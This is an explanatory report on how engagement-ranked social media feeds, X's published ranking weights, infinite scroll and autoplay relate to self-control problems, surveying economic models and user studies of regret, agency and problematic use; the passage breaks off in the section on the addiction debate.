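# Engagement-ranked social media feeds and self-control: what studies of limiting the feed show

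## Ranked feeds, self-control and the measures tested

A newsfeed, or feed, is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a social media platform shows when a person opens it. The simplest kind is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts the person follows, newest first. Large platforms mostly default to engagement-based ranking, in which the platform predicts how likely the user is to engage with each available post and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement near the top. Engagement here means the actions a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits.

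Many people who use engagement-ranked social media feeds say they scroll for longer than they meant to. To find out whether changing the feed helps, researchers have re-ordered it, hidden it, or added a prompt, a wait or a limit, and then measured what people did. The results depend a good deal on which part of the design they changed.

### How a platform puts posts in order

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest platform to describe because it publishes code. In March 2023 it became the first major platform to make its engagement formula public, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The company has since rewritten the system, and the notes to its May release (X, 2026) describe the new one step by step.

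When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A machine-learning model then takes the user's recent history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of a list of actions. The May list had fifteen. Most are welcome to the platform (like, reply, repost, watch the video, linger on the post), and four are not: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

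Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, weightᵢ is the number the company assigns to that action, and Σ means "add these up over all the actions". Unwelcome actions have negative weights. The software then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

Suppose two posts reach this stage for a user who cycles. A close friend has written about moving to another city, and a stranger has insulted cyclists. Asked the next morning, the user would say the friend's post was the one worth seeing. The weights and predictions below are invented.

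| Action | Weight | Friend's news: prediction | Adds | Stranger's insult: prediction | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Time spent looking | 0.01 per second | 10 seconds | 0.10 | 40 seconds | 0.40 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.005 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| **Score** | | | **0.80** | | **1.25** |

The insult ranks first, though the system is working correctly and its predictions may be perfectly accurate. The sum doesn't include what the user would choose on reflection, so that preference counts only to the extent that some countable action happens to reflect it. The order also depends on the reply weight, which the company chose. With these predictions, the insult ranks above the friend's news only if that weight is more than about 3.6.

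Something similar seems to happen on the real platform. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a standard questionnaire about their personal values. The researchers compared each person's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts that person followed, and found that posts that conflicted with the person's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that matched them. The study doesn't show that this made anyone scroll for longer.

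X has not always published the weights in its ranking formula. The 2023 release included them, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 version of that older code set all 30 weights to a default of zero and omitted the values in actual use. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its working weights on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the files by the blogger JOPR, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and 0.004 for each second of viewing, and says the sum now includes about sixty predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the same figure for replies, down from 13.5 in the 2023 code. The weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will act, not the number of replies a post has already received, so rare actions need large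 weights to have a noticeable effect. Viewing time can matter even at 0.004 a second, because a 2% chance of a like adds only 0.01, the same as two and a half seconds of viewing if the seconds enter the sum unscaled.

The ranking system makes further adjustments to the score after the sum. JOPR lists a reduction for repeated posts by one author and a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. In the example, that multiplier would lower the insult's score to about 0.94, still above the score of the friend's post.

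The figures go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest files in early December 2026, Mick put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, down from −43.2 in August. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs, as Bekavac and Mayer also point out. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language, but not to disclose their code. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user.

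### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

Ranking reaches people through other design features. Infinite scroll loads more posts automatically, so the feed has no end. Autoplay starts a video, or the next video, without a tap. Notifications prompt people to return to the app. Without these features, people would have to decide to turn the page or press play, and would have to think of opening the app themselves. Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It?*, name infinite scrolling and constant notifications among the features that users say undermine their intentions, and suggest a switch to turn autoplay off.

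Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications might well keep people on a platform that ranked nothing, since a chronological feed can scroll forever too. In practice, they work together with ranking. The ranking software chooses what infinite scroll shows next, so a user who reads a thirtieth post does so partly because it appeals to them and partly because the page has no end. Autoplay can add viewing time before a user has chosen to watch a video, and predicted viewing is one of the terms in the ranking score. Notifications can use the same software. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, the push-notification service calls a recommendation service. Someone who stays for forty minutes has been exposed to ranking and all of these features together, and no record of that time can separate their effects.

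An experiment can isolate the effect of one feature of a feed if it changes only that feature, but few experiments do. Switching people to a chronological feed changes the order of posts and also removes posts from strangers, but keeps the infinite scroll. Hiding the feed removes ranking, scrolling and content together.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of rank. Outside researchers cannot reorder Reddit's live page of popular posts, so they showed 585 people screenshots of it. Each screenshot held ten posts, and the researchers rotated the same ten through different positions. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection by about 40%, although participants rarely named position as a reason for their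 choice. This control made the setting artificial. The screenshots had an end, nobody could leave for another app, and the study measured which posts people chose rather than how much time they spent.

### Habit against intention

In this report, a self-control problem is a gap between how much a person uses a service and how much they would choose to use it on reflection. For example, someone who wanted to scroll for five minutes but scrolled for twenty has a self-control problem. Heavy use alone does not qualify, so a person who scrolls for two hours every evening and is content with that does not have one.

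Psychologists often explain the gap with a dual-systems account, which *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) applies to Facebook. System 1 covers behaviour, especially habits, that surroundings or moods trigger without conscious thought. System 2 covers behaviour that follows from goals, intentions and rules a person is holding in mind. Self-control is the capacity of System 2 to override System 1 when they conflict.

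Suppose a student opens Facebook to message a friend. A conscious goal produced that action, so it was under System 2 control. But the page opens on the feed, a photograph catches the student's eye, and the student starts scrolling. Twenty minutes later the student shuts the laptop without having sent the message. On this account, the feed triggered a habit, and the posts then crowded the goal out of working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at one time. On another day the student may open Facebook first thing in the morning just because the laptop is open. In that case there is no goal to forget, so a measure that works by reminding people of their purpose would first have to get the student to form one.

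Li and Gao apply this division to the ranking formula. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions and replies and quotations as slow, considered ones, and point out that in a weighted sum, many predicted fast reactions can make up for a lack of slow ones. The classification seems weakest for replies. An angry reply to an insult about cyclists takes some typing but perhaps very little reflection, and Stanford HAI describes people engaging with posts because the posts anger them. Other researchers have used the conflict between impulse and reflection to build formal models of what a platform learns when it observes only behaviour.

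### The kinds of measure

A digital self-control tool is an app, browser extension or setting meant to help people use a device or service as they intend. Lyngs and colleagues found 50 such browser extensions for Facebook alone in 2018. They sort self-control tools into four types, following an earlier review of what such tools do.

| Type | Example | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Block or remove | Newsfeed Eradicator hides the Facebook feed | Takes away what triggers the habit |
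| Track use | A page shows minutes spent per day | Lets the person compare use with intention |
| Keep goals in view | Focusbook asks why the user opened Facebook and later repeats the answer | Holds the goal in working memory |
| Reward or punish | Timewaste Timer takes money once use passes a set limit | Puts an immediate cost on carrying on |

Blocks vary in strength. Users can dismiss a soft limit when they reach it, but they can't immediately lift a hard block. Either can serve as a commitment device, a restriction that people place on their own later choices. Friction is a small added effort or delay, such as a six-second wait before an app opens. It is hard to classify in the table because it is a very weak block but may also work by giving people time to remember why they wanted to open the app.

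Zhang and colleagues instead divide supports into internal and external. Internal supports change the experience, such as by replacing an endless feed with a limited set of posts, while external supports, such as timers and locks, monitor or restrict the experience without changing it. This only roughly matches the difference between changes inside an app and controls outside it. An extension that hides the feed alters the inside of Facebook, though it comes from a third party. Zhang and colleagues also counted a page of usage statistics and a time-limit message as external, though they put both inside a Twitter app they had built. Re-ranking a feed is clearly an internal change, but it has no obvious place among the four categories in the table.

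### What makes a study informative

Lyngs and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook in Chrome with 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them. They used random assignment, so chance alone decided which version of the site each student got. One group had the feed removed, and another got goal reminders. The third, the control group, saw a white background instead of the usual light grey, a change that should make no difference. If exams or being observed reduced everybody's use, the control group's use would fall too, and the researchers would not credit that fall to the other two designs.

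Randomly splitting only 58 people into three groups can still leave the groups uneven. The study therefore began with a two-week baseline period, when the researchers left Facebook unchanged and recorded ordinary use. They then introduced the changes for two weeks and removed them for another two to see whether any effect lasted.

Studies also differ in how they measure use. Some rely on self-reports, which often correspond poorly to what people actually did on their devices, and people who know a study's purpose may adjust their answers. Others use software that logs visits and minutes. Logs can also be wrong. The software in this study occasionally missed the end of a visit, and the researchers discarded 144 of about 120,000 visits because they appeared to last more than an hour. Logs also do not show whether someone lapsed or changed their mind, so researchers still need to ask people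 how much control they felt.

The log also recorded only what students did in a browser on their laptops, so a student who moved the scrolling to a phone would have looked, in the data, like one who had stopped. Such displacement, in which use shifts to another app, site or device when something restricts the first, is possible in almost every study of this kind. Lyngs and colleagues could check for it only by asking the students, and their survey after the middle fortnight included questions about Facebook on the laptop and on the phone.

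## Models of how maximising engagement can work against users

A ranking formula like X's leaves out what the user would choose on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) asked how much trouble that omission could cause by itself. They assumed a platform that wants its users to be as well off as possible but sees only what they do, so it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users. They compared it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

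### A user with two sets of preferences

The user in this model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, a looser version of System 1 and System 2. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. The user meets items (posts or videos) one at a time, and four quantities decide what happens:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective side while its interest lasts
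- W, what the same time would be worth spent elsewhere
- q, the "span", which is the chance after each item that the reflective side still wants more
- p, the "moreishness", which is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to

While the reflective side is interested, the session runs for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the user, who still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to impulse. This overrun averages p/(1 − p) items. Adding the two stretches gives

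Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The overrun makes the session longer but less valuable to the user. The platform observes only the session's length, so it can't tell whether a long session came from lasting interest or a long overrun.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how engagement can rise while the user's benefit falls. Suppose the user has the same chance of continuing after each item, whatever the reason. If that chance is 0.9, a session averages 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items, and if it is 0.95, a session averages 20. Suppose also that the time each item takes is worth 0.5 to the user. A feed that averages ten items worth 0.6 each gives the user a net benefit of 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +1.0, while a feed that averages twenty items worth 0.4 each gives 20 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −2.0. A ranking system that maximises items viewed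 would choose the second feed.

The second feed's posts could be just as good as the first's. In the full model, the same totals arise if the user views ten items worth 0.8 each before losing interest, then ten more worth nothing, for 8 units of value over 20 items, or an average of 0.4. The table keeps the item value of 0.8 and the ten-item span of interest, and changes only the moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
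|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +3.0 |
| 0.50 | 11 | +2.5 |
| 0.80 | 14 | +1.0 |
| 0.857 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.909 | 20 | −2.0 |

Nobody in the model would actually reach the last row, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app and correctly forecasts the overrun. A user who expects to lose 2.0 stays away, so sessions would lengthen to 16 items and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who one day goes "cold turkey". They also prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

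So users stay with the −2.0 feed only if they misjudge it, open it without thinking, or have some other reason to be there. There is some evidence of misjudgement. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked American adults to predict their use of social media, browsers and YouTube on their phones, and the control group underestimated its use by about 4%. That error seems too small to explain why users stay. Someone who underestimated the twenty-item feed by 4% would expect about 19 items and would still expect to be worse off for opening it.

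Maximising engagement can also reduce value without increasing moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed differs from the most valuable one, it either has higher moreishness, or has a longer span and less value per item. Their example of a longer span is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With the same deduction per item for the viewer's time, twenty items worth 0.54 each give a net value of +0.8, less than the +1.0 from ten items worth 0.6 each. The ranking leaves the viewer worse off, but a self-control tool would not help, because the viewer never watches for longer than they want to.

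The same paper describes when maximising engagement works well. If no item is very moreish and all are worth roughly the same, the most engaging feed is also close to the most valuable. Moreish items can also be more valuable, in which case engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge.

Later models still treat the user as divided, but change what the user or the platform can do. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) scores items separately for enrichment and temptation. It argues that users choosing a ranking system at the outset would always reject the engagement-based one, because their planning side makes that choice. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the user's reflective side commits in advance to a pattern of engagement, which the algorithm observes and responds to, so users can steer the feed, though doing so takes effort.

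### Platforms that choose how addictive to be

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) replace the well-meaning platform with one that earns money from attention and chooses how addictive to make its service. Here, a feature is addictive if it makes the service less worth joining but makes each extra minute more attractive to someone who has joined. This could happen through habit, for example, if past use raises the standard by which people judge today's session, so that they need more time to get the same satisfaction.

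In the example that Ichihashi and Kim chart, the benefit from a platform is 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is time spent and d is addictiveness, and each unit of time reduces the user's net benefit by 0.5. With no addictive features, the user of a single platform spends 0.69 units of time and gets a net benefit of 0.15. The platform does better by raising d until the user spends 1.0 units and gets a net benefit of zero. It doesn't raise d further because the user would leave.

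A competitor helps users who have attention to spare, since they can leave for something better. When users have little to spare, a platform can grow only by taking minutes from its rival, so both make themselves more addictive. Users can then be worse off with two platforms than with one.

Ichihashi and Kim also consider a "digital curfew", a cap on total use. In the example, capping time at 0.69 makes addictive features useless to a single platform, so the platform drops them and the user gets the 0.15 back. Two platforms under the same cap would still compete over how the user divides the time, so their addictiveness is about 0.09 and the user's gain is about 0.11. Platforms that charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention choose no addictiveness, although the price can leave users worse off than a free, addictive service would.

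No individual in this model would voluntarily adopt a cap. One person's cap doesn't change how platforms design their services, and people who have joined already spend the amount of time that is best for them given the design, so a cap could only take options away. The model therefore fits badly with the self-control problem, because it explains why a service might be worse than it could be but not why anyone would want help to stop using it.

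*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models addictive content as lengthening sessions but making people less likely to come back. A platform that tracks return visits, and not just minutes per session, therefore has some commercial reason to limit such content.

### Users who stay because others do

Both models assume that a user who gets nothing from a platform can leave and be no worse off than if it had never existed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using 2023 data from American college students. Their main samples held 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. To measure how much money students would accept to give up their accounts, rather than how much they used them, the researchers had them choose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for four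 weeks in return for various sums. Students knew that one of their choices might be carried out. The average answers were as follows:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, after researchers have offered to pay all other participants there to quit | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

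About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to lose access. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people would rather use a platform than be the only one not using it, but would prefer that it didn't exist. Students most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. A separate group of 272 people answered the same questions about map apps, and on average they wanted to be paid if everyone was to lose access, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result.

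The averages should be interpreted cautiously. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more than those who agreed. The median Instagram participant would still have wanted to be paid about $10 for everyone to deactivate, so a minority with strong feelings pulled the average below zero. The mass deactivation also never took place, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage this anywhere. Instagram participants had put the chance of it happening at about 45%.

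Such a trap is a different problem from scrolling for too long. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people with perfect self-control could fall into one, and a platform with a chronological feed could presumably create one. Design may still matter. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue for regulating features that raise demand by making it more unpleasant to stay away.

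### Whether use shows what people value

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Applied to social media, this gives engagement-based ranking a strong defence. Nobody has to open Instagram, and deleting the app takes seconds. Regular users have opened it thousands of times and know what they will find. Complaining about the app takes little effort, while using it takes time people could spend on something else, so their use looks like better evidence of what they value. People also don't rush to use the controls on offer. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in August 2026 that a feature meant to help teenagers regulate their time had lower uptake than he had hoped (NPR, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026).

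Prediction from behaviour also helps people find things they want. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) presents a model of Netflix in which better recommendations raise engagement because they lead viewers away from the popular default and towards the title they value most. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which consumers gained substantially from personalised rankings, compared with everyone being shown the bestsellers, though some gained much more than others.

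A defender can also ask why the reflective side's judgement should take priority. Someone who regrets last night's scrolling no longer feels the tiredness or boredom that made it appealing, and may have forgotten what it was good for. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective side's point of view as an assumption and don't argue that it is always right.

The Netflix evidence applies only partly to feeds, because choosing a film is more deliberate than letting the next post load. Even for films, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) avoids precise claims about viewers' welfare. It estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommendations add, but different mechanisms could lead to the same choices and have different implications for welfare. The $55 that TikTok users wanted is also ambiguous, because part of it would compensate them for being left out.

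The best reply to the defence also relies on people's choices. Allcott and colleagues gave some of their roughly 2,000 participants an app that could set daily time limits, most of them hard blocks. Although there was no reward for setting limits, 78% of those participants set ones that constrained them and kept them to the end of the study. On average, people gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the function, which cut logged use of the tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. If every minute of scrolling were worth the time it took, such a limit could only take away something good, and nobody should pay for one. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes the motive as people not trusting their future selves to stick to a goal.

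Someone who sets a limit in the morning and resents it at night has made two conflicting choices, and revealed preference has no rule for deciding which one shows what they value. This is enough to refute the claim that people value all the time they spend, but they may still value most of it, since participants with access to limits spent about 84% as much time on those apps as the control group. The participants had volunteered, and the surveys had walked them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expected that simply offering the limits would have a smaller effect, which may partly explain why Instagram's own tool attracted few teenagers.

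### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when someone hides the feed, gets a reminder or sets a limit. Kleinberg and his co-authors discuss reminders, and Ichihashi and Kim discuss limits. The other predictions are inferences from each account's assumptions.

| Account | Hiding the feed | Reminders | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse against reflection (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Less use. The user gains if the feed's net value was negative and loses if it was positive | Much shorter sessions if the feed is very moreish, little change if it isn't | A gain if the limit falls near the point where interest ends. A tighter limit cuts wanted items |
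| Chosen addictiveness (Ichihashi and Kim) | One user loses whatever the feed was worth | No effect, since nobody overruns | No gain for one user. A cap on everyone can make platforms less addictive |
| Collective trap (Bursztyn and colleagues) | One user misses what friends see. Hiding it for the whole group could help | No effect on the fear of missing out | More useful for a group than for one person |
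| Revealed preference | A loss | A nuisance at most | A loss, so people should refuse limits or lift them |

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as one more item in the feed, with little value and little moreishness. It gives the user's reflective side a chance to take over, so the user carries on if still interested and leaves if they had only kept scrolling on impulse. Autoplay makes the reflective side less likely to regain control.

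In their model, reminders can also help a person while increasing use. Suppose a person avoids a feed with a moreishness of 0.909 because opening it would mean a loss of 2.0. If reminders lowered the moreishness to 0.80 without making the feed worse in any other way, opening it would be worth +1.0, and the person would go from viewing no items to viewing 14 a session. A researcher who measured only use would conclude that the reminders had backfired.

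### The size of the effect

None of these models can show how large the effect is on a real platform. In the two-feed example, the result depends on how much the items in the longer session are worth to the user. At 0.4 each the user loses 2.0, but at 0.55 the user gains 1.0, the same as from the shorter feed. No one can determine that value from usage logs. Ichihashi and Kim also leave open which features of actual services correspond to their "addictiveness".

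*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies an economic model of addiction to large-scale records of short-video use and reports severe addiction patterns. If Kleinberg and his co-authors are right, though, we can't tell from records of behaviour alone how much of that viewing people wanted. The Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, says a key challenge for regulators is telling addictive features from merely engaging ones, and asks for access to platforms' data. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They combined a model with an experiment, and the estimate depends on the assumptions of both.

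Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could watch whether people leave straight after a break reminder, or whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. It could also ask users how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stay. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), where p is the moreishness of the feed. If people who want to see ten items typically see fourteen, p is 0.8.

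## What users report about unintended use and regret

To find out whether people stay on apps longer than they want to, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, surveyed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, who used social media for more than an hour or two a day. For a week, software on each phone sent a short survey whenever the person left one of twelve apps. People rated their regret from 1 to 7 and compared the time they had spent with what they had intended, from "much less" (1) to "much more" (7). This method, called experience sampling, reaches people soon after the event, before they have forgotten or reinterpreted it.

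Across the 1,445 answers, unintended use and regret were milder than the word "doomscrolling" suggests. Half the sessions lasted less than a minute and a half. Regret averaged 3.46, a little below the scale's midpoint of 4, and the comparison with intended time averaged 4.19, a little above it. Ahmed and colleagues report that 81.3% of sessions scored 4 or more on the question about intended time, but that presumably includes many sessions that lasted about as long as planned.

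Regret correlated more strongly with the gap between intended and actual time (0.48) than with the length of the session (0.20). When the researchers put both into one model, the estimated effect of length halved and the effect of the gap hardly changed. That fits the idea that heavy use is not a problem in itself. However, the comparison favours the gap because of how the data were collected. The phone recorded length, whereas people reported the gap and their regret in the same survey after the session, and someone annoyed with themselves may well give a high answer to both. Asking about intentions before the session would have been a better test.

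Regret was also about 0.3 points higher between midnight and 10 a.m., even after accounting for longer sessions at night. Ahmed and colleagues say regret was higher after people used a work app, but the range of plausible values for that effect includes zero.

### Scrolling instead of something else

Even a session that goes as planned can interfere with a person's other goals. Reinecke and Hofmann, in *Slacking Off or Winding Down?* (2016), used experience sampling to record 1,094 episodes of media use by 215 people. According to Lyngs and colleagues, 61.2% of those episodes conflicted with another goal. The study covered media in general, so the figure is not an estimate for social media feeds.

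A conflict between media use and another task doesn't mean that the person chose badly. Someone who watches a film with an email unanswered may be right to watch it. Reinecke and Hofmann separated media use for recovery from media use for procrastination. Recovery was associated with enjoyment and, through it, greater well-being, while procrastination was associated with people thinking worse of themselves and, through that, lower well-being.

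Habit seems to be part of the explanation. *Procrastination out of Habit?*, a 14-day diary study of 347 people, links procrastinating with media to automatic choices, which strong media habits make more likely. The diaries covered television and computers as well as phones, so people probably procrastinate this way even without a ranked feed. Aalbers et al. (2022) logged 221 students' phone use for 30 days, asked them about procrastination five times a day, and found only weak links between phone use and procrastination.

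### Which parts of an app people regret

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, looked inside the apps. They logged which features 29 Android users opened in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk over a week, surveyed them about regret and then interviewed them. They describe three routes to regret:

- People check posts from accounts they follow out of habit, and soon run out of anything rewarding.
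- Recommendations that sit beside a feature people opened on purpose, such as the suggested posts next to Instagram's search, draw them off course.
- Short recommended videos lead people to watch "just a bit more" until they have watched for a long time.

The first of these would survive in a chronological feed.

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues studied 17 American Android users in July and August 2024. When participants opened an app, the researchers asked why, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. each participant reviewed the day's screenshots and rated the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". An AI model sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders 79% of the time.

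People most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comments. Posts from accounts they followed came next, and they regretted messaging and searching least. They also regretted sessions most when they had opened the app with no particular goal. Both results held when Guo and colleagues controlled for session length.

This comparison is between strangers' posts and posts from accounts people chose. Platforms often rank both, so the result isn't necessarily evidence against ranking. The two kinds of post also tend to appear at different times. On Instagram, participants tended to start with messages and followed accounts and to see more recommended posts after about a minute. Someone who is tired or avoiding an essay may stay long enough to reach the recommendations, and would have regretted the evening whatever the app showed. Controlling for session length and stated purpose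 doesn't rule this out.

The same data include many cases like the student who opens Facebook to message a friend and ends up scrolling. Of 136 sessions that people began in order to communicate, 90 included something else. Yet average regret was 3.02 in those 90 sessions, compared with 2.87 when people only communicated. Sessions that people began in order to browse averaged 3.95, so people regretted planned browsing more than getting sidetracked from communicating. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who has sent the message may be satisfied despite the scrolling that follows. Asking people why they have opened an app is also a kind of goal reminder, so participants may have drifted less than they normally would.

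### Feeling in control on YouTube

Lukoff and co-authors, in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), asked what made people feel in or out of control of their time, rather than what they regretted afterwards. They surveyed 120 American users of YouTube's phone app, recruited from a website for paid online tasks. All had watched at least three hours in the past week, by the app's count. Each named three things about the app that made them feel most in control and three that made them feel least in control. The table lists the nine features they named most often.

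| Feature | Times mentioned | Share of mentions that said "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | 55 | 98% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Play controls | 24 | 12% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |

Playlists also start the next video automatically, and nobody complained about them. People may therefore have disliked autoplay because somebody else had picked the video.

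Only about a quarter of the roughly 99 complaints about recommendations (some 24) were that the suggestions were too hard to resist. Some 42 concerned dull or repetitive suggestions, and about 33 concerned the lack of settings. More accurate predictions would deal with the complaints about dull or repetitive suggestions but probably add to those about irresistible ones. Participants who found the suggestions relevant split almost evenly over whether this gave them more control or less.

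People also tend to credit themselves when they feel in control and blame the app when they don't. In this survey, users attributed being in control to their own willpower in 28 answers, but attributed a lack of control to it in only one. This is a reason to slightly discount everything users say about what an app made them do.

### Absorbed scrolling

Some people can't say afterwards what they were doing. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read*, Baughan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe this as normative dissociation, an everyday state in which attention narrows so far that people lose track of themselves and of time. Other examples are getting lost in a novel and driving home with no memory of the road.

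In one study, 43 American Twitter users tried a custom version of the app for four weeks. After three minutes of use, and every 15 minutes after that, the app displayed a prompt asking whether they agreed that they were using it "without really paying attention". Eighteen people agreed at least once, and they agreed 58 times in total. In interviews with 11 participants, some spoke of wasted time and anger at themselves. Others valued this inattentive use as a rest, and one compared it to sitting down with a book for half an hour.

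The custom app's home feed was chronological, although some versions of the app also included popular tweets. People can evidently become absorbed without much ranking. The study couldn't test whether they do so more often in a ranked feed, because none of its participants used one.

### How many people have a problem

In May 2018, Facebook researchers surveyed 20,505 American users and joined their answers to server logs from the previous four weeks. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) classed people's use as problematic only if they reported serious harm, such as losing sleep "very often" or damage to relationships "very much". They also had to report either "very little or no control" over their time on the site or strong concern about missing posts. After weighting the answers by age, gender and time spent, the researchers estimated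 that 3.1% of Facebook's American users met both conditions.

They call this an upper bound, meaning that stricter definitions would give a lower figure. The number of people who scroll for longer than they meant to could still be higher, because the figure excludes somebody who loses an hour every night but feels "a little control". It also includes people who feel completely in control but lose sleep and worry a great deal about missing posts.

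Compared with similar users, the problematic group spent 21.6% more time on Facebook, made more of its visits late at night, and sent 62.7% more messages. It spent a 7.7% smaller share of its time in News Feed and a 17.9% larger share on profiles. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people are trapped in hours of unintended scrolling. But because the group spent more time on Facebook overall, multiplying the averages (0.923 × 1.216 ≈ 1.12) suggests that it spent about 12% more minutes in the feed than other users did. The group also rated its time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable and was 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated an account.

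Guo and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that people regret browsing rather than messaging, but they compared sessions, while Cheng and colleagues compared people. Both could be right, because people who are having a hard time may message heavily without regretting it (those who had recently been through a break-up were 2.4 times as likely to be in the problematic group).

Other estimates are far higher. Lyngs and colleagues give a range from this 3.1% to 47%, with the top figure coming from a study of Malaysian university students. Age explains some of the difference, since Americans under 25 were almost twice as likely as older users to report problematic use. But doubling 3.1% would give only about 6%, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from how studies define problematic use. If 20% of people report harm, 20% report poor control, and half of each group report both, a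 researcher who requires both will find 10%, and one who accepts either will find 30%. Moving the cut-off from "very often" to "sometimes" would raise both numbers.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has produced more than one prevalence figure. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Raychoudhury (2021) says that a second internal study also asked people whether they felt guilty about their use, and found a higher prevalence. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) adds that asking how often people struggle to manage their time on Facebook assumes that they do struggle, which could inflate the result. Meta was defending itself against a newspaper report, but its point about wording is fair.

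### The dispute over "addiction"

Those who call heavy use an addiction argue that a feed offers an almost endless supply of small rewards for almost no effort, and that people learn to seek them much as gamblers do. They also point to standard questionnaires, on which some users report several of the symptoms that clinicians look for in other addictions, including preoccupation, failed attempts to stop and damage to work or relationships. Baughan and colleagues cite studies in which people with weaker impulse control use their phones more.

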